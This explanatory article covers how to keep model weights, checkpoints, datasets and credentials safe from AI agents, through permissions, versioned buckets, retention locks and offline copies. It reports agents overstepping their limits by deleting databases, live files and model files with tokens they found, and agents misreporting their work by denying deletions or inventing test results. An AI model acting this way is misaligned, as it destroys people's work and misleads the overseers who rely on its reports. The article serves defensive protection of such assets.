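# Keeping model weights and other critical assets out of AI agents' reach with remote versioned storage

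## What does it mean to keep an asset out of an agent's read-write path?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a file editor or an interface to a cloud service. Companies and research groups use agents to write software and, increasingly, to do machine-learning work such as preparing data, starting training jobs and comparing results. Agents need access to files and credentials such as passwords to do this work, and an agent that can change something for a good reason can also delete, overwrite or copy it by mistake. An asset is in an agent's read-write path if the agent can read or change it through its own actions, using files or credentials. An asset is completely out of the path if the agent can do neither. For files that the agent has to use, the practical aim is to let the agent read them but not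 change them.

The concern is lasting effects outside the agent. CAISI, the AI centre of the US standards institute NIST, took comments on agent security until March 2026. It limited the request to systems that can cause "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself", as Hansen reported for the trade outlet MeriTalk.

### How an agent acts

The large language model (LLM) inside an agent only produces text. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition, "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and then describes the loop. A surrounding program, called the harness, sends the model a list of messages containing standing instructions, the user's request and descriptions of the tools. The model returns either an answer or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool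 and its arguments, such as the shell and the command `ls /data`. The harness parses the text, runs the command, appends the output to the list and sends the longer list back. This repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the harness reaches a maximum number of steps.

A file's safety depends on what happens when the harness runs a command. The operating system checks whether the account running the command may delete the file, and the check is the same whether a person or a model came up with the command. On a laptop, that account is usually the user's own, with all of the user's privileges. On a server, it tends to be a service account. An instruction in the prompt ("never touch the checkpoints folder") may change what the model proposes, but not what a command can do once the harness runs it. Pirch and colleagues therefore treat the model as a wholly untrusted component,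 as an operating system treats its users, and want protections that hold whatever the model outputs.

Restrictions inside the harness give only limited protection. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing file access between February 2024 and March 2026. In 77 of them, the harness's rules covered its built-in file tools but not the shell, so an agent blocked from opening a file with the reading tool could still print it with the `cat` command. An agent can also reach whatever the programs it starts can reach. In one of the paper's examples, an ordinary build command runs a script hidden in a malicious software package, and the script reads the user's SSH key, a file used to log in to remote machines.

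Engineers use "blast radius" to mean everything that one mistaken or hostile action can damage, and permissions determine its size. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five partner agencies, also ties risk in general to permissions and advises organisations never to grant agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Speed makes a large blast radius worse. In *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that desktop security developed around people, who act slowly and have something to lose. The agent in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* deleted a company's entire database in nine seconds.

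### A team, a model and its files

The running example is a research team that has an agent fine-tune an openly published language model with 70 billion parameters on rented GPUs (the processors that do most AI computation). Fine-tuning means training the model further, here on the team's own data. The parameters, or weights, are the learned numbers that make up the model. At 2 bytes each, they take up 140 GB. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes training as compressing knowledge, statistical regularities and habits of reasoning into these numbers, so anyone who has the files has most of what the training produced.

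During training, the team saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights, often with the state needed to resume after a crash. That state can be several times larger than the weights. For each weight, a common training method stores a more precise copy and two running averages, at 4 bytes each. Adding these 12 bytes to the 2 bytes for the weight itself brings a full checkpoint to 14 bytes per parameter, or 980 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model.

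These files can sit on the GPU machine's own disk or in a bucket, which is a container for files in remote object storage. Programs reach a bucket through network requests, and each bucket has its own permissions. Mounting remote storage makes it appear on the machine as an ordinary folder. To use a bucket that isn't public, a program presents a credential, usually a string of characters called a key or token, which proves to the storage service which account is making the request.

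The table lists what the team could lose. The costs assume round figures of $3 per GPU-hour for a five-day run on 32 GPUs (32 × 120 × 3 = $11,520) and $10 each for 20,000 human-written training examples.

| Asset | Assumed size | Way to rebuild it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | 140 GB | Download again, if the publisher still offers that version | About 19 minutes at 1 gigabit per second |
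| Checkpoints, including the finished model | 980 GB each in full; 140 GB for weights alone | Train again from the last surviving copy | Up to five days and $11,520 |
| Datasets | Public text, plus 100 MB of written examples | Download and reprocess the text; pay people to write the examples again | Hours of computing, plus $200,000 |
| Evaluation data | A few MB | Write new test questions | Weeks of expert time; old scores no longer compare |
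| Credentials | A few KB | Revoke and reissue | Minutes, once the team knows which ones leaked |
| Logs | A few GB | None | Permanent loss |

An asset's size is a poor guide to its value. The written examples would fit in an email or two, but replacing them costs about 17 times as much as the training run. The base weights are enormous but nearly free for this team to replace, though they would be far from free for a company that had trained the base model itself. Repeating the fine-tuning would give a similar model but seldom an identical one, which matters if the team has already published results. The cost of recovery also depends on how much survives. *My AI coding assistant deleted my production model*, a founder's account, reports that an assistant he told to "clean up the tree" removed a model file that had taken months of work. Nobody else has confirmed the account.

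Logs are easy to forget because nobody uses them until something goes wrong. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance describes a scenario in which an agent that installs software patches has write access across the file system. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. If the fine-tuning agent can delete its own logs, the team may not be able to tell which checkpoints it touched.

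### Three routes to the same file

An agent's most obvious route to an asset is through the file system. If the finished weights sit at `/data/models` on the GPU machine, one wrong command can delete them. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), found that a handful of unexpected deletions by the model GPT-5.6 came mostly from runs with full file access and no sandbox (an environment that limits which files and system functions commands can use). If the team mounts its remote bucket as a writable folder, the delete command works on it as it would on a local disk. Moving the weights to remote storage therefore stops an agent from destroying them through a file path only if the storage is left unmounted or mounted read-only.

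Keeping an asset off the machine's file system does not stop an agent that has a token for the storage service, because a single request to the service can delete an object that has never had a path on the machine. The agent will generally have some token, since the training job has to fetch the base weights and save its checkpoints. Tokens are often stored in configuration files and in environment variables, which are named values that programs pass on to the programs they start. Some cloud machines also issue a temporary token to any local program that requests one from a local address, so hiding files would not keep that token from the agent.

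The protection then depends on what the token permits, and permissions tend to grow. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes an organisation that gives a purchasing agent broad access to reduce friction and reviews the permissions only once, at deployment. It also warns of keys that never change or that several agents share. The research team could easily make either mistake, since the quickest way to get a failing upload to work is to give the agent an administrator's token.

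The indirect route is harder to see. The agent writes something that a more privileged program or person later runs or trusts, and never touches the asset itself. Suppose a nightly maintenance job with full rights over the bucket runs a script to remove old checkpoints, and the script is in the code folder that the agent edits. A wrong file pattern in that script would make the job delete the finished model, and the storage service would record a legitimate request from a legitimate account. Some file formats for weights can also carry code that runs when someone loads the file, so a team leader who opens the agent's checkpoint on her own laptop runs that code with her own permissions. The same happens when a colleague pastes a wrong command from instructions the agent wrote.

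Security researchers call the privileged party in such a case a confused deputy because it uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Li and colleagues describe a multi-agent version, in which an agent with few privileges induces a more privileged one to carry out a sensitive operation. They use the term "implicit delegation" for cases where agents exchange work through shared folders or stored notes and one triggers another's actions without a clear chain of authorisation. None of this requires bad intent, and moving the weights to a bucket doesn't prevent it. If anything, the move adds a deputy, since something now has to copy the agent's good results into the protected store.

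### Secrecy, correctness and availability

An asset can be harmed in different ways that need different remedies. Security engineers speak of confidentiality, integrity and availability. For model weights, confidentiality means that they stay secret from people who should not have them, integrity means that they are the same numbers that training produced, and availability means that they are there when a job needs them. Li and colleagues apply these terms to agents and note that all three can fail without an attacker, through model errors, bad configuration, or a recovery mechanism that replays an old action on data that has since changed. They count deletion as a failure of integrity. For stored files, it is more practical to count a missing file as a loss of availability and to keep integrity for files that are present but wrong, because a missing file soon causes an error, while a wrong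 one may load and run for weeks.

Object versioning is a storage setting that keeps the earlier version of a file when somebody overwrites or deletes it. It protects correctness and availability, but not secrecy. If a thief copies 140 GB of data, the original is unchanged, and restoring an earlier version doesn't undo the theft. Zhong and colleagues write that credentials "cannot be unread", though their owner can at least revoke them. Versioning can even slightly weaken secrecy, because if someone accidentally saves a password in a file and the file is later deleted, the old version still contains the password.

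Among the 207 reports with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, Zhong and colleagues class 44% as harmful writes, 39% as deletions and 17% as leaks of secrets. Old versions could undo the writes and deletions, which make up about five in six of these cases, but I would not rely on that proportion. The reports mostly concern coding agents on people's own machines, and people are more likely to report harm they notice. They may miss a leaked key, because copying it leaves the original in place.

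The most important property also varies by asset. Secrecy doesn't matter for the base weights in the example, which are public, but it is nearly all that matters for credentials. Evaluation data should be kept secret from the agent itself, because if it can see the answers to the test questions, a high score for the model it trained means little. The agent should have neither read nor write access to those files.

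### Two senses of "air gap"

Vendors and engineers often describe protected storage as air-gapped. In the strict sense, an air gap is an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and between which data moves only manually, under human control (Shirey, 2007, *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*). Shirey's example is a person carrying a disk between two computers on opposite sides of a room. Later definitions also exclude wireless connections. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* requires a computer that cannot connect physically or wirelessly, and a draft for the CA/Browser Forum, an industry body that sets rules for issuers of website certificates, adds "or wirelessly" to Shirey's definition (quoted in Josefowitz, 2022).

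The looser sense, more accurately called logical separation, covers systems that share a network but are kept apart by permissions, encryption keys and locks. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a backup store of this kind. According to its *Logically air-gapped vault*, AWS holds the encryption key and every vault has a lock with a minimum retention period of at least seven days. A post on the AWS storage blog adds that the backups sit in accounts belonging to the service, not the customer. These barriers are real, but customers restore their data with ordinary commands over the network, and AWS (2025) announced that backups can now go straight into the vault without anyone carrying them there. The vault is therefore not an air gap by Shirey's definition. IBM's *What is an air gap?* accepts the looser usage but rates logical and cloud air gaps as less robust and more practical than physical ones.

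The research team's bucket fails the strict test for the same reasons. The training job has to fetch 140 GB of base weights and upload checkpoints at three in the morning, so there is a live connection and a program starts the transfers. A delete request from the agent could not cross a true air gap. With logical separation, the request reaches the store, which rejects it under a rule that someone with enough privileges can change.

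The team can't strictly air-gap its working storage, if only because nobody can walk into the GPU provider's building with a disk after every checkpoint. It can air-gap the finished model, though. A team member can copy the 140 GB from the bucket to a portable drive, unplug the drive and put it in a drawer. The same drive also has room for the written examples that would cost $200,000 to replace.

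## What happens when agents and valuable data share a disk or an account?

An offline backup helps only if someone made it before the accident. Without one, recovery depends on where the other copies are, and they are often on the disk that the agent writes to or in an account whose token it can use. The reports that Zhong and colleagues collected give the broadest picture of the damage. Five cases made public in 2026 show in more detail where the surviving copy was, if there was one.

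### What 290 public reports contain

Zhong and colleagues drew 205 of their 290 reports from GitHub issues, the public pages where users report software faults. The rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of security flaws (11). The reports concern 13 agent products, led by Claude Code with 97, Codex with 61 and Cursor with 37. They exclude duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

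Zhong and colleagues sorted the 290 reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits with a demonstrated working attack, and 83 weaknesses, meaning flaws that nobody had shown to cause damage. They analysed 100 reports by hand to define the labels, had an agent label all 290, and compared its answers with their own on the first 100. They then reviewed its output and refined the definitions. Some labels remain a matter of judgement. The researchers held the harness partly responsible in 226 reports in an earlier version of the paper and in 218 in the newer one, so a gap of a few reports between two categories means little.

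The figures on damage come from the 207 incidents and exploits. The deletions among them include whole drives and home directories. The harmful writes are less dramatic. Agents replaced source files with placeholder text, cut files to zero bytes, or replaced real data with generated data. A checkpoint damaged this way would still have the right name in the right folder.

In 42% of the cases, the harm extended outside the project folder the agent was supposed to work in. It affected system files in 15%, the user's other files in 14%, and secrets such as keys in 13%. A small mistake was sometimes enough. One agent tried to delete a file named with a single tilde but didn't mark the tilde as literal text. The shell replaces an unmarked tilde with the path to the user's home directory, so the command deleted that directory instead. The research team in the running example would therefore gain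 little by moving its weights to another folder on the same machine.

In 180 of the 207 cases, Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user was able to undo the damage. Of those 180, 23% ended in total loss and 17% in partial loss, so 40%, or about 72 cases, were not fully recovered. In 31%, recovery was easy, for instance with one command in Git, the standard tool for recording successive versions of code. The remaining 29% took the user substantial effort, such as restoring from backups. Some of the partial losses were of work the user had not yet saved in Git. The unrecoverable cases probably also include some leaked credentials.

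Late discovery makes recovery harder, because most backup systems discard old copies after a while. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where this is known and only later in 10%. In the other 8% (the figures are rounded), the affected user never noticed, and a security researcher reported the harm. The agent's own account is little help in discovering harm. In 68% of the cases with a known reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results or recovery steps.

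Few of the reports involve attackers. Zhong and colleagues attribute 130 of the 290 reports to a model choosing an action that did not match what the user wanted, and 21 to prompt injection, in which text planted in a file or web page carries instructions for the model. Explicit prohibitions often failed. The model ignored an instruction in 38 reports, and in 28 the harness had dropped the instruction when it shortened a long session. Human approval also offered little protection, since in 80 reports the user had switched it off or was approving everything without checking.

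These reports can't give an accident rate because they don't include the total number of agent sessions or users. If two million people used these products during the period, the 158 confirmed incidents would come to one for every 12,700 users. If only one incident in a hundred was made public, the true figure would be one for every 127, and the reports give no reason to prefer either figure. For the same reason, they can't be used to compare accident rates between products. Claude Code has 97 reports and Copilot has 28, but the difference may reflect more Claude Code users, longer unsupervised sessions or a busier public bug tracker.

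Similar caution applies to the recovery figures. People who get a file back with one command have little reason to write about it, so permanent losses probably make up less than 40% of all accidents. The study still shows that permanent losses happen with many different products, usually without an attacker.

### Backups within the agent's reach

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files. The deletion took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The developer had asked for eleven repairs to software that analysed historical stock-options data, and had told the agent to copy the relevant files, work on the copies, test the repairs and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went smoothly, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. For the eleventh, the agent had to delete an old test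 copy of the project and build a new one.

The old copy held 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows file system entry that looks like a folder but leads to a different folder on the same computer, and these led back to the live files. The agent wrote its own Python script for the clean-up. Volný's Czech article *AI dostala přístup k počítači* adds that the script had a safeguard against following symbolic links, a similar kind of pointer, but that it did not cover junctions. The script followed the junctions and deleted the live files. The developer and the agent had each taken a precaution, but neither protected the live files from a script running under an account that was allowed to delete them.

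Git normally keeps a project's saved versions in a hidden folder called `.git` inside the project, and the script also deleted the parts of that folder that hold file contents and history. Git's index survived, but it was only a list of 7,221 file paths, with no saved contents left to restore.

TechRadar reports that commenters on Reddit told the developer that regular uploads to GitHub would have prevented the loss. A remote copy would have helped, though perhaps less than they thought. The index lists the files that Git tracks. If this was the only Git repository in the project, Git was tracking at most 15% of the 48,218 lost files, and an upload to GitHub would have left out the rest. The only source for the story is the developer's post, which is no longer online, and neither TechRadar nor Volný mentions any files being recovered.

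PocketOS also lost the backups it could see, but it recovered its data. The company makes reservation and payment software for car-rental firms and similar businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion, the nine-second case mentioned earlier, to 24 April 2026. Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* quotes a long post about it by the company's founder, Jer Crane. An agent in the coding product Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway.

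The agent needed a token to do that, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He writes that he didn't know it could also delete volumes, and that he would never have stored it if he had. When asked afterwards for its reasons, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. Models produce such explanations after the event, so this one is weak evidence of what led to the command.

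Railway and Crane agree on how the deletion happened. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that Railway offers tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and that the token used here covered the whole account. He concedes that the token creation process did not make clear which kind to choose. The delete request was valid, and Railway's API carried it out at once. The same deletion through the website would have taken effect only after 48 hours, with an option to cancel.

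Railway's *Backups* describes how customers can schedule daily, weekly or monthly backups of a volume. The two accounts differ on what happened to PocketOS's backups. Crane, citing a line in the documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, concludes that the agent destroyed both. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion spread to the backups, making them "look unavailable" to the customer. Either way, PocketOS could not restore anything itself. Its backups would have helped if the database had been corrupted, but not if someone deleted the volume.

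More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Reports that end there and describe a permanent loss are out of date. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back, Tom's Hardware describes the restoration as apparently complete, and Financial Express reports that Crane later confirmed it. Abdelwahab also mentions "disaster backups" that Railway keeps at another site, even for customers who have not set up backups, but he does not explicitly say that the data came from one of them.

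A thread on Railway's help forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, shows a limit of the PocketOS rescue. A customer who had accidentally deleted a large part of a live database with a database command asked for the same help PocketOS got, and was told that the two situations were very different. The PocketOS agent had deleted a volume, and Railway keeps a snapshot when that happens. A command inside the database leaves the volume in place and changes only its contents, which a hosting provider cannot easily tell from ordinary use. If an agent overwrote a checkpoint on a rented disk, the checkpoint's owner would be in the same position as the customer on the forum.

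Railway has since changed its API to delay all deletions by 48 hours, and it delays the deletion of backups too. That would have been plenty of time for Crane, who knew about the loss almost immediately, but it would be too short for many of the people in the YoloFS study who found out late.

### Synchronised files and a failed backup

Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that in November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update page numbers in an old set of constitutional law notes and went to lunch. When he came back, the agent had found one wrong page reference but had not yet corrected it. A message told him that it had also accidentally deleted his final syllabus for the autumn and a set of class notes from 2023.

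Baude recovered everything through Dropbox's version history, according to NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead*. Dropbox synchronises a folder on a computer with a copy on its own servers, and it also keeps earlier versions of the files for a time. Synchronisation alone would not have saved his files, because it copies deletions as well as edits.

It is less clear whether the agent could have reached those versions. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent asked Baude either to recover the files himself or to let it try again through a browser. That suggests it could open Dropbox there under his login. If so, it may have had permission to damage the old versions too, in which case they survived because no command touched them.

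Cloud storage failed to protect files in an older case from the YoloFS collection. To save space, Apple's iCloud can replace a file on a computer with an empty placeholder while the contents stay on Apple's servers. An agent copied these zero-byte placeholders and then removed the originals, which Zhong and colleagues report destroyed 110 legal documents. Although the contents were on a remote server, the command run on the computer still deleted them. A bucket mounted as a writable folder has the same weakness.

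The best-known case of autumn 2026 is also the most doubtful. In October, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge* from 22 November to some time in 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared, and with it several hundred days of work. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* summarises a report in the newspaper Aftonbladet, whose unnamed sources say that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent deleted the season.

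TV4's explanation changed as the story spread. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, the broadcaster first blamed a technical failure and said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an agent had acted on its own, but noted that most production companies now use AI. TV4 later announced that its investigation had found "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. Reports disagree about how far Lindqvist's denial went. Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* quotes her as flatly rejecting the story, whereas Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that she did not entirely rule out AI involvement.

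The rival explanations overlap, since an employee who gives an agent permission to delete files on a production server has also made a human error. The agent's involvement remains an allegation, because nobody has published a log or a command that would show an agent at work. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* notes that TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private.

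No one disputes that the backup failed, but TV4 has not explained why. It may have been on the same server, or it may have stopped running months earlier without anyone noticing. Mastiff would have been just as unable to recover from a disk fault or an employee's typing error. The raw footage survived, so editors can cut the season again, much as a team that still has its dataset can retrain a lost model. In both cases, the expensive work has to be redone.

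### Why model weights are exposed

*My AI coding assistant deleted my production model*, a founder's account from May 2026, describes the loss of `best.onnx`, a face-detection model in ONNX, a widely used format for trained models. After the file vanished, the founder had Claude Code search his logs. It found 47 uses of `rm -rf` between August and November. This command deletes folders and everything in them without asking for confirmation. He writes that every use followed a request to clean up. Some may have been harmless, because `rm -rf` is also the normal way to remove temporary folders.

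Files had been disappearing for months before that. Each time the founder asked, the assistant said it had done nothing, and he began to doubt his own memory. He was able to settle the question from the logs only because the clean-ups had not deleted them.

The founder replaced the lost model by training a new one from scratch with more data. He reports 95–98% accuracy for the new model, compared with 90% for the old one. The comparison is shaky because during the rebuild he also found that a fault in his test program had been hiding the model's real performance. With the old file gone, he could not run the old model through the corrected test to get a baseline.

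Developers who lose source code can often recover it from Git. Weights seldom have that protection because Git suits text files that change by a few lines at a time. Git keeps every saved version, and by default anyone who copies the project downloads the entire history. Training slightly changes nearly all of a model's numbers, so successive checkpoints have few identical stretches that Git could store only once. Ten full checkpoints from the running example would total 9.8 TB, and every new team member would have to download most of that to get the code. GitHub also rejects ordinary files larger than 100 MB. Even if a team splits the 140 GB of finished weights into files of a few gigabytes, each file is far over the limit.

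Teams tend to list their weight files in `.gitignore`, the file that lists what Git should not track. Git then has no saved version of the weights to restore, but `git clean -fdx` can still delete them. Developers use this command to return a project folder to its original state, and it removes everything Git does not track, including ignored files. An agent that ran it when asked to "clean up the tree" would leave all the saved code in place and delete every checkpoint in the folder.

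An extension called Git LFS gets around the size limit by keeping large files on a separate server and putting only a small pointer into Git. It protects only the versions that somebody has saved and uploaded, and a training job that writes a new checkpoint every few hours will not save and upload each one this way unless the team sets it up to. A face-detection model can be as small as a few megabytes, so the founder's may well have fitted into ordinary Git. He now recommends three backups: one local, one in the cloud and one in Git.

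### Where the surviving copies lay

In both cases that ended in full recovery, a service provider had routinely kept a copy. Baude could access his old versions himself. Crane could not access Railway's copy, and for more than a day he did not know whether one existed. That lack of access probably also explains why the copy survived, because the agent was using Crane's authority and his token did not extend to the provider's own backups. The research team could get the same protection by keeping a copy under an identity that neither the agent nor its token can use. It should not expect the GPU rental company to have made one.

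The table compares five cases by where the backup was relative to whatever did the damage. The cases cannot show how often each outcome occurs, because there are only five and all drew attention from the press or an online forum.

| Case | Loss | Route | Could the same authority reach the backup? | Recovery | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Company database | One request to the hosting provider, with an account-wide token | Yes for the customer's backups; apparently not for the provider's own copy | Apparently complete, after more than 30 hours | Strong: customer and provider agree on the main facts |
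| Options-data project, September 2026 | 48,218 live files and the Git history | Clean-up script that followed junctions out of a test copy | Yes: the Git history was on the same disk | None reported | Weak: one Reddit post, since deleted |
| *The Challenge*, October 2026 | Finished edit of a television season | Allegedly an agent with access to the production server | Unknown; the backup failed | None for the edit; the raw footage survived | Strong for the loss, disputed for the agent's role |
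| William Baude, November 2026 | Syllabus and lecture notes | Deletion in a folder that Dropbox synchronised | Possibly, through a logged-in browser | Complete, from version history | Good: the owner's own account, with a screenshot of the agent's message |
| Face-detection model, published May 2026 | Trained model file | `rm -rf` during a clean-up | No backup mentioned | None; the founder trained a new model | Weak: one unconfirmed account |

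## How does versioned remote storage make deletion and overwriting reversible?

Baude got his lecture notes back because Dropbox had kept earlier versions of them. Object versioning protects files in a bucket in a similar way. An object is a stored file with its name, called a key, and some descriptive data. Without versioning, a bucket keeps only one object per key, so uploading to an existing key replaces the old file, and deleting the object removes it permanently. With versioning, the service keeps every upload to a key as a separate version with its own ID.

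Versioning is off by default in S3, AWS's storage service. According to AWS's *Retaining multiple versions of objects with S3 Versioning*, it always applies to the whole bucket. The owner can later suspend versioning but can't return the bucket to its original unversioned state. Files already in the bucket when the owner turned versioning on have the version ID "null", which matters if the owner suspends versioning.

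### One weights file in a versioned bucket

Suppose the research team uploads its finished 140 GB model as a single object. An agent then uploads a different model of the same size to the same key, and later deletes the object in a clean-up. The table shows what happens to the object after each of these requests, a restore, and two deletions that name a version.

| Request | Stored afterwards, newest first | Result of an ordinary read | Total size |
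|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the finished model | A | A | 140 GB |
| Upload the wrong model to the same key | B, A | B | 280 GB |
| Delete the key | Delete marker, B, A | "Not found" | 280 GB |
| Copy version A to the same key | C (same contents as A), delete marker, B, A | C | 420 GB |
| Delete version A by its ID | C, delete marker, B | C | 280 GB |
| Delete version C by its ID | Delete marker, B | "Not found" | 140 GB |

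After the second upload, A is a noncurrent version. Ordinary reads no longer return it, but a program with the right permission can still fetch it by its ID. An ordinary delete request, which names only the key, then adds a delete marker, an empty placeholder that becomes the current version. Programs that try to read the file now get a "404 Not Found" error, and AWS's *Working with delete markers* explains that the usual listing requests leave the file out too. Only a request for all versions shows it. The file looks as lost as in an unversioned bucket, so a team that didn't know versioning was on might spend five days retraining the model while its weights were still stored.

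Deleting the marker is the quickest way to undo a deletion, but here it would bring back B, the wrong model. The team wants A, so it copies A to the same key. AWS's *Restoring previous versions* also describes permanently deleting the newer versions until the right one is current. S3's web console supports only that method. Copying is safer because it destroys nothing, so a team that picks the wrong version can copy another.

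The last two requests in the table each delete a specific version, which AWS's *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket* warns can't be undone. Deleting A alone does no harm because C has the same contents, but deleting C as well destroys the last good copy and leaves only the wrong model, hidden under a delete marker. AWS's *Troubleshooting versioning* adds that S3 generally can't recover a deleted version, so the team shouldn't count on AWS to restore its data as Railway did for PocketOS.

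### What can still destroy old versions

Versioning makes ordinary deletions reversible, but deleting a specific version is permanent, so permissions have to prevent it. AWS requires the `s3:DeleteObject` permission for every deletion, and also `s3:DeleteObjectVersion` for a deletion that names a version. A token with only the first permission can hide a file but not destroy it. An administrator's token normally has both, and a Python example in AWS's documentation deletes every version of an object in one line. An agent with such a token could easily write the same line if it were told to free up space.

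Bucket owners can also require a code from a separate device to delete a specific version. Ordinary deletions don't require the code, according to AWS's *Deleting Amazon S3 objects*, but they are reversible.

Lifecycle rules can destroy versions without any delete request. These rules automatically delete or move objects, usually at a certain age, and most versioned buckets need one because old versions otherwise accumulate indefinitely. With the setting described in AWS's *NoncurrentVersionExpiration*, the owner chooses how many days S3 keeps a version after it stops being current. The owner can also have S3 keep up to 100 of the newest noncurrent versions. S3 permanently deletes the rest. The days are counted from the overwrite, so under a 30-day rule, if an agent today overwrites a model that has been in the bucket for a year, S3 still keeps the old version for 30 days.

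Rules that count versions can fail much sooner. Suppose a rule keeps the 12 newest noncurrent versions and lets S3 delete older ones after a day. A faulty script that uploads a broken file every minute would push the good version out of the newest 12 within 15 minutes, and S3 could delete it the next day. The script would need only upload permission. A rule based on days alone doesn't have this weakness, but anyone with permission to edit the rules can shorten the period from 30 days to one, and S3 will then delete the versions that are past the new limit.

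Suspending versioning keeps existing versions but stops new ones from accumulating. S3 then gives each upload the ID "null", and the next upload to the same key replaces it. According to AWS's *Deleting objects from versioning-suspended buckets*, an ordinary delete while versioning is suspended also permanently removes any version with the ID "null". If a team uploads its base weights before turning versioning on, they have this ID too. If the team later suspends versioning to save money, an ordinary delete would destroy the base weights and leave the same kind of delete marker as a harmless deletion.

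Old versions are also useless if nobody can decrypt them. Customers can have S3 encrypt their files with a key that they manage in a separate AWS service, and AWS warns that deleting such a key normally makes the data unrecoverable. Deleting one key could therefore ruin every version of every file in the bucket without any request to the bucket. The key service imposes a waiting period of 7 to 30 days, during which the customer can cancel the deletion. The key can't decrypt anything during that period, so a job that reads the weights will probably fail and alert the team, but the team would get no such alert about an archive that nobody opens for a month. Customers can't delete the keys that AWS manages for them, so those keys are safer for a team that worries mainly about loss.

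Closing the AWS account removes access to everything in it, including the encryption keys. Versions in the same account can't protect against that.

### Locks that last until a set date

A retention lock stops users from deleting a stored version before a certain date. S3's lock works only in versioned buckets. It has two modes, which AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes. In governance mode, users with a special permission can delete the version early or change the lock. In compliance mode, nobody can delete the version or shorten the lock, not even the root user, who has full control over the account. The only way to remove the data early is to delete the whole account.

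Governance mode stops an agent whose token lacks the special permission, but it protects less well against people who have that permission. When they override the lock through a program, the request must say so explicitly. S3's web console adds that statement automatically, so an administrator could delete a locked version there without realising it was locked.

Compliance mode removes that risk, but a team that locks the wrong files can't unlock them and must pay to store them until the lock expires. Anyone with permission to set locks can also extend them. AWS suggests testing the settings in governance mode first. The owner can also cap the length of locks in the bucket's policy, which would reject a date with the wrong year.

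Neither mode protects the key. If an agent sends an ordinary delete request for a locked file, S3 reports success and adds a delete marker. S3 also accepts uploads of other files to the same key. The locked version remains, and S3 rejects requests to delete it by ID, but a program that reads the key gets either an error or the wrong model unless it requests the locked version by its ID.

Fixed dates suit backups better than a model still in use, because nobody knows when the team will retire it. S3 offers an event hold for such cases. The lock lasts as long as the hold is on, and releasing the hold starts a countdown of, for example, a year. A legal hold has no end date, but anyone with the relevant permission can remove it at any time, so it is closer to governance mode than to compliance mode.

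"Soft delete" is a looser term for a deletion that at first only hides the data. AWS uses it for delete markers, while other services use it for a setting that keeps deleted objects for a fixed number of days. Railway's 48-hour delay follows the same principle. Unlike a lock, a soft delete lets the deletion go ahead but gives the owner time to notice it, and how much time depends on the service. In S3, the hidden version stays until a lifecycle rule or a delete request for that specific version removes it.

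### Git repositories, unversioned buckets, snapshots and synchronisation

Hugging Face runs a website where developers publish models and datasets in repositories based on Git. The large files are stored outside Git, as with Git LFS. Each saved state, called a commit, covers all the files in the repository, so a user who goes back to an earlier commit gets weights, configuration and vocabulary files that belong together. S3 instead keeps a separate history for each object. If a team splits its model into 30 files, anyone restoring it has to find 30 matching versions.

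In March 2026 Hugging Face added Storage Buckets, which keep no version history. Hugging Face (2026) presented them as working storage for files that change often, including checkpoints, the extra data needed to resume training, and the records and memory of AI agents. Uploading to an existing name overwrites the file in place, and Hugging Face's *Storage Buckets* states that deletions are immediate and permanent. The buckets accept many of the same commands as S3, so a team could easily assume that they can also keep versions. If the research team sends its checkpoints there, it gets fast storage and a copy away from the GPU machine, but an agent with a token that can write to the bucket can still destroy everything in it.

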